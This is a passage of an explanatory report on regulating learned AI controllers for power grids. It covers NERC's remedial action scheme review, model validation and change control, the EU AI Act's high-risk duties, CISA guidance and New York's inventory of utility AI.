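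Siemens Energy received a better-described award for "From Static to Adaptive Grids: Autonomous Topology Control at Scale". Its partners are Los Alamos National Laboratory, the University of Virginia and the Orlando Utilities Commission, a Florida utility. The software is meant to generate safe switching options and rank them by risk, technical limits and operators' preferences. The company says operators will review every recommendation before anyone acts on it, despite the word "autonomous" in the title. In the first phase, the team will build an open-source prototype and compare it with traditional power-flow methods.

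Another stated goal is recommendations that operators will accept, but operators may accept a familiar switching plan that does little or reject an unfamiliar one that would work better. Nearly all the Genesis awards are first-phase projects of this kind, meant to find out whether an approach deserves more money.

The programme also includes "grid foundation models", which Brookhaven National Laboratory trains on voltages, power flows and frequency. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven says they can make studies of connecting a new data centre up to a thousand times faster. Such a model predicts how the grid would respond, so it could replace part of a twin or a safety shield, but it doesn't choose actions.

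### Closed loops without learning, and AI without control

Some automated systems without learned policies have had closed-loop control for years. Tsinghua University traces its research on closed-loop voltage control for Chinese grids to 1995. Such systems are usually called automatic voltage control (AVC). Grid Mind's developers used the same abbreviation for "autonomous voltage control", so a reader who learns that a Chinese province runs AVC in closed loop could easily assume that it uses a learned controller.

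Self-healing distribution grids cause similar confusion. China Daily (2025) reported in September that State Grid's Zhejiang company was expanding feeder automation and "one-click" load transfer. These functions move customers between feeders, but a click means that a person starts the transfer. The article doesn't mention a learned controller, and its description fits conventional fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR).

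A two-month trial in Nantong, a city in Jiangsu, used "AI algorithms" to correct uneven loading of the three phases on low-voltage circuits, but the AI does not seem to have controlled the switching. According to Xinhua Silk Road, the algorithms helped choose the areas where load varied most, and workers installed automatic adjustment devices there. The devices then moved the load.

Other projects are still plans or do not involve operating a grid. A national list of 93 energy projects that use AI includes a control hub for big-city grids, led by State Grid's Zhejiang company. In *国网浙江电力6个项目入选国家能源局“人工智能+”能源试点项目清单*, 徐 and 张 (2026) write that the hub is meant to cover everything from sensing to control, but they describe equipment still to be developed. Xinhua's *China's Xiong'an New Area develops AI-based smart grid dispatching system* (2026) does not explain how the system works or what authority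 it has. China Southern Power Grid (2026) demonstrated an agent that wrote a distribution planning report in ten minutes, including recommendations on network layout, but engineers can check such a report for weeks before building anything.

In a small trial in Hangzhou, a utility fitted 16 data terminals to 40 devices in an industrial park, including inverters, batteries and wind turbines, according to Sxcoal's *Zhejiang microgrid joins grid dispatch in 1st three-tier coordination*. On 24 August, the utility controlled the park's equipment remotely to correct a voltage outside its limits at a 10-kilovolt transformer. Nothing in the account suggests that the control was learned, but a learned controller could use the same kind of connection to reach real equipment. A park with its own batteries and generation would be a sensible place to try one in closed loop, provided that the utility can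 disconnect the park from the main grid if the controller makes a mistake.

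## What do the rules require before an automatic controller goes live?

In North America, an automatic scheme that trips generators, sheds load or reconfigures the transmission grid needs approval from an outside reviewer before it goes into service. Starting in December 2027, the European Union will require testing, logging and human oversight for AI that serves as a safety component in electricity supply. Neither set of rules mentions learned grid controllers, and many such controllers would fall outside one or both.

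### Does a learned controller count as a remedial action scheme?

NERC's glossary defines a remedial action scheme (RAS) as a scheme that detects "predetermined System conditions" and automatically takes corrective action. A typical RAS monitors two important lines and disconnects a power station if both fail, because the remaining lines couldn't carry the station's output.

The binding standard for these schemes is PRC-012-2. When FERC proposed approving it, it quoted the standard's purpose as ensuring that the schemes don't introduce "unintentional or unacceptable reliability risks". FERC approved the standard in September 2017, in *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard*. NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2* gave the industry 36 months to prepare, so the standard took effect in January 2021. Earlier versions had left regional bodies to fill in the criteria, and FERC ruled those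 versions unenforceable, according to Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*.

Several of the topology controllers described earlier act only when a line passes a set loading, such as 95%. That is a predetermined condition in the ordinary sense, even though a developer could argue that a neural network responds to any grid state. A controller that opens transmission lines by itself can also do as much harm as a conventional scheme, so a reviewer would probably treat it as one.

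The glossary also lists exclusions, and several of them matter here.

| Learned controller | Probably a RAS? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Topology control of transmission lines, closed loop | Yes | It reconfigures the grid automatically |
| Central control of emergency load shedding | Yes | The exclusion for low-voltage shedding covers only separate local relays |
| Remote switching of reactors and capacitors to regulate voltage | No | NERC excludes this if operators would otherwise do it manually |
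| Advisory tool | No | NERC excludes automatic sequences that only an operator can start |
| Feeder restoration | Usually no | Local distribution is outside the bulk electric system |

A controller that moves transformer taps at several substations is a harder case, because the exclusion for tap controllers covers only those that measure and act at a single station.

Because operator-started sequences are excluded, a transmission controller can run in advisory mode for years without this review and then need it the day it goes into closed loop. The owner should therefore start the review well before the advisory stage ends.

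### What the reviewer would ask

The owner sends a description of the new scheme to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees a wide area of the grid. The coordinator has four full calendar months to review it against a checklist, unless the two agree on another schedule. An early draft of NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2015) explains that this period matched existing practice. If the coordinator finds a reliability problem, the owner must resolve it before the scheme goes into service.

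The description has to cover the conditions the scheme responds to, the action it takes, and its detection logic and settings. An engineer can write these down for a conventional scheme, but for a neural network the equivalent is an unreadable file of weights.

The owner also has to show that if one faulty component makes the scheme operate when it shouldn't, the grid will stay stable and within its equipment and voltage limits, with no cascade. A conventional scheme has only a few possible actions to simulate. With a learned controller, one bad meter reading could trigger any action on its list, so the owner would have to simulate them all. At 42 seconds per simulation, as in the French study cited earlier, the 50 actions in the easiest *RL2Grid* tests would take 35 minutes on one processor core for each operating state. The full set of 73,328 would take about five weeks. A short list of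 allowed actions therefore makes the review much easier and the controller safer.

Under NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2023), the grid must also meet the performance requirements for the original event even if a component fails when the scheme needs to operate. Owners often install duplicate equipment for this reason, but two computers running the same policy will make the same bad decision.

The standard's main weakness for learned control is that both tests start from a component that malfunctions. A policy that makes a harmful choice from correct readings, with all its equipment working, isn't clearly covered by either.

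The rules are lighter for a "limited impact" scheme. Such a scheme can't cause or contribute to cascading, instability, voltage collapse or poorly damped oscillations, whether it operates by mistake or fails to operate. A learned controller with a few small actions might qualify. In the earlier shield example, two line openings could each pass a check and still cause a severe overload by morning, so the owner would have to consider sequences of actions as well as single ones.

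After the scheme goes live, the grid's planning coordinator must re-evaluate it at least every five years. NERC explained in a 2015 draft that changes in network topology or operating conditions can alter a scheme's effect. A topology controller may change the topology several times a day, so the evaluation would have to cover the arrangements it can create, not just the one in place when the study begins.

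The owner must also take part in a functional test at least every six years, or every 12 for a limited impact scheme. Each time the scheme operates, the owner normally has 120 days to help determine whether it responded as designed. That is little work for a scheme that operates once a year, but a topology controller that acts every day would require 365 analyses a year. It is also hard to judge whether a learned policy responded as designed unless the owner recorded beforehand what it should do.

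The rules are probably hardest to meet when a controller is retrained. Any change to a scheme's logic beyond correcting existing errors requires a new review. Retraining can change decisions that were previously right, so a developer would have a weak case for calling it error correction only. If each review takes four months, the owner could install at most three retrained versions a year.

### Validating models and controlling changes

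NERC's binding standard on model validation, MOD-033-2, requires planning coordinators to compare their models with the real grid at least every two years. They must check both the steady-state power flow and, if a suitable disturbance has occurred, the response to it. The standard sets no common tolerance, and each coordinator writes its own guidelines for deciding which differences are unacceptable.

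The stated purpose of NERC's *Reliability Standard MOD-033-2* is to support the building of planning models. The twin used to train a controller may be a different model, perhaps one built by a vendor, so a planning coordinator can comply fully with MOD-033 even if nobody has validated that twin. The standard does not cover twins of distribution feeders.

NERC has asked FERC to approve a successor, MOD-033-3 (FERC, 2026). NERC's August 2025 draft, *MOD-033-3* (2025), changes the stated purpose from collecting accurate data and building models to achieving and maintaining accuracy, which would suit a digital twin better.

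NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard MOD-033-3* (2025) explains that the draft allows power-flow models to skip explicit validation if they are built from the same data source as the state estimator's cases. This keeps the models consistent and prevents copying errors, but it won't reveal a mistake in the shared data, such as a wrong line impedance.

For the more important control systems on the transmission grid, NERC's cybersecurity standard CIP-010-4 requires the owner to keep a record of the installed software, authorise changes to it and check that the changes haven't weakened the required security controls. At the highest-impact sites, the owner must normally test a change first, either on a separate system or on the live one in a way that limits harm.

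These tests cover security controls such as access and open network ports, so a controller could pass them and still make terrible switching decisions. The standard also doesn't specify whether a new file of neural-network weights is a software change or new data. A careful owner would treat it as software and record the file's digital fingerprint, so that nobody could install a retrained policy without authorisation.

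### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists AI "intended to be used as safety components" in the supply of electricity as a high-risk use. A safety component performs a safety function, or would endanger people or property if it failed. An introductory recital, which guides courts but is not binding, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function.

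A controller for emergency load shedding would very probably qualify, since its purpose is to prevent a collapse. Many controllers that relieve overloads would too, because an overheated line can sag into a tree. A voltage controller meant only to reduce energy losses is a less clear case, which would depend on whether a bad setting could endanger anyone or damage property.

If a grid came to depend on a learned controller for routine operation, the utility could also cite the recital to argue that the controller was necessary for the grid to function and therefore wasn't a safety component. Under that reading, greater dependence on the controller would reduce the utility's duties. The part of the definition about dangerous failures is a good reason to reject this argument, but only a court can settle the question.

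An advisory tool can be covered too. The Act's definition of AI includes systems that produce recommendations, and the classification depends on the system's purpose, regardless of whether a person or the system carries out the action. Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A program that sorts old fault reports would probably be exempt, but a tool that recommends which line to open when the operator has two and a half minutes to act probably would not. The provider makes this judgement first and must document it when claiming the exemption.

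For a high-risk system, the main duties are these:

- **Testing:** The provider must test the system before it enters service, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.
- **Logging:** The system must record events automatically throughout its life, and the utility must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Human oversight:** Trained people must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it safely. They must also know about the danger of relying on it too much.
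- **Robustness:** The system must cope with errors and faults, if necessary with a backup.

The Act requires human oversight that suits the risk, the system's autonomy and the way it is used. That doesn't mean a person must approve every command, so a controller that sheds load within three seconds isn't automatically illegal. The utility would have to show that its staff can supervise the controller in other ways, such as by setting its limits and switching it off.

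The provider of an electricity-supply system assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. A utility that builds a controller for its own use is the provider, so it would assess itself. NERC's process is stricter on this point because the reliability coordinator can refuse approval. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and assessed the change in advance. This exception could make regular retraining easier than under PRC-012.

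The Act covers testing in real-world conditions but not tests on an offline twin. Before completing the full assessment, a provider may run a real-world trial for up to six months and extend it by another six. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The invented promotion plan described earlier includes 12 months in advisory mode and then 12 in closed loop on five feeders, so a utility following it would have to meet the full requirements partway through.

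The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but that year's Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses, including electricity supply. A controller already in service when the duties begin will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. This exemption gives utilities some reason to install controllers early, which a safety rule should discourage.

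### Guidance from CISA and its partners

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), covers machine learning, including reinforcement learning, and is voluntary, according to its disclaimer.

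The agencies' advice on testing closely matches the staged approach described earlier. Operators should begin on infrastructure built for testing, starting with simple simulations that allow quick changes and moving on to realistic systems with hardware in the loop. The AI should enter the live system only after enough of this testing, and then for further tests. The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

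Other recommendations would be useful in a vendor contract. The vendor should tell the utility if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take an inappropriate action, and the utility should control when AI features are on. Logs should distinguish the AI from human users and ordinary machines. The utility should set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. It should also first consider whether an established technology already meets the need, which is a fair question for anyone who wants to replace working FLISR software.

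The recommendation to "continuously update and refine AI models" with new operating data makes sense for a program that predicts equipment failures. It needs more care for a controller that switches lines, because each update could require months of review under PRC-012. The agencies ask for validation in simulation before deployment but don't say how much of the testing should be repeated after an update.

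### New York's inventory

State regulators oversee most of the distribution network, where NERC's standards seldom apply. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report twice a year on their use of AI, with first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The order covers gas and water as well as electricity (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

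Each utility must list every AI use in its operations and disclose its policies and procedures, Utility Dive reports. The commission will compare those procedures with common frameworks for governing AI. Its definition of AI includes systems that only make predictions or recommendations, so a learned controller in advisory mode should appear on the list. The commission says it doesn't know how widely utilities use AI. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, mentioned customer service, inspections and mapping, none of which involves switching the grid.

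Reporting is mandatory, but the published accounts describe no requirement to test a controller before it goes live. The commission plans to use the reports to decide what regulation is needed. Connecticut has not gone as far, because the petition that WSHU reported is only a request, though it also includes questions about outside vendors.

### No pass mark

None of these rules or guidelines sets a numerical standard of performance for a learned controller.

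| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Who decides what is good enough? | Role of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRC-012-2 | Yes | The reliability coordinator | Main evidence on the grid's response, alongside functional tests |
| MOD-033-2 | Yes | The planning coordinator, for its own models | Compared with measurements |
| CIP-010-4 | Yes | The owner, for security controls | Not required |
| EU AI Act | From December 2027 for listed uses | The provider | One possible kind of test |
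| CISA guidance | No | The utility | A step before live testing |
| New York order | Yes, but only to report | Not yet decided | None reported |

PRC-012 comes with numerical limits, but they apply to the grid after particular failures, not to how often the controller chooses badly. Two controllers with error rates of 1% and 0.001% could both pass if the grid stayed within those limits in every case the reviewer examined. The AI Act comes closer to limiting error rates because it requires "probabilistic thresholds", but the provider chooses them. CISA's guidance includes performance targets only in a fictional example about generator maintenance, where the goal is 25% less downtime.

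Simulation is normal evidence in a RAS review, but results from a twin are not sufficient because the owner must also test the installed equipment. No rule specifies how closely a twin must match the real grid before its results count. Before testing starts, an owner who wants approval for a learned scheme should therefore agree with the reliability coordinator on the highest acceptable rate of harmful decisions and the largest acceptable error in the twin.
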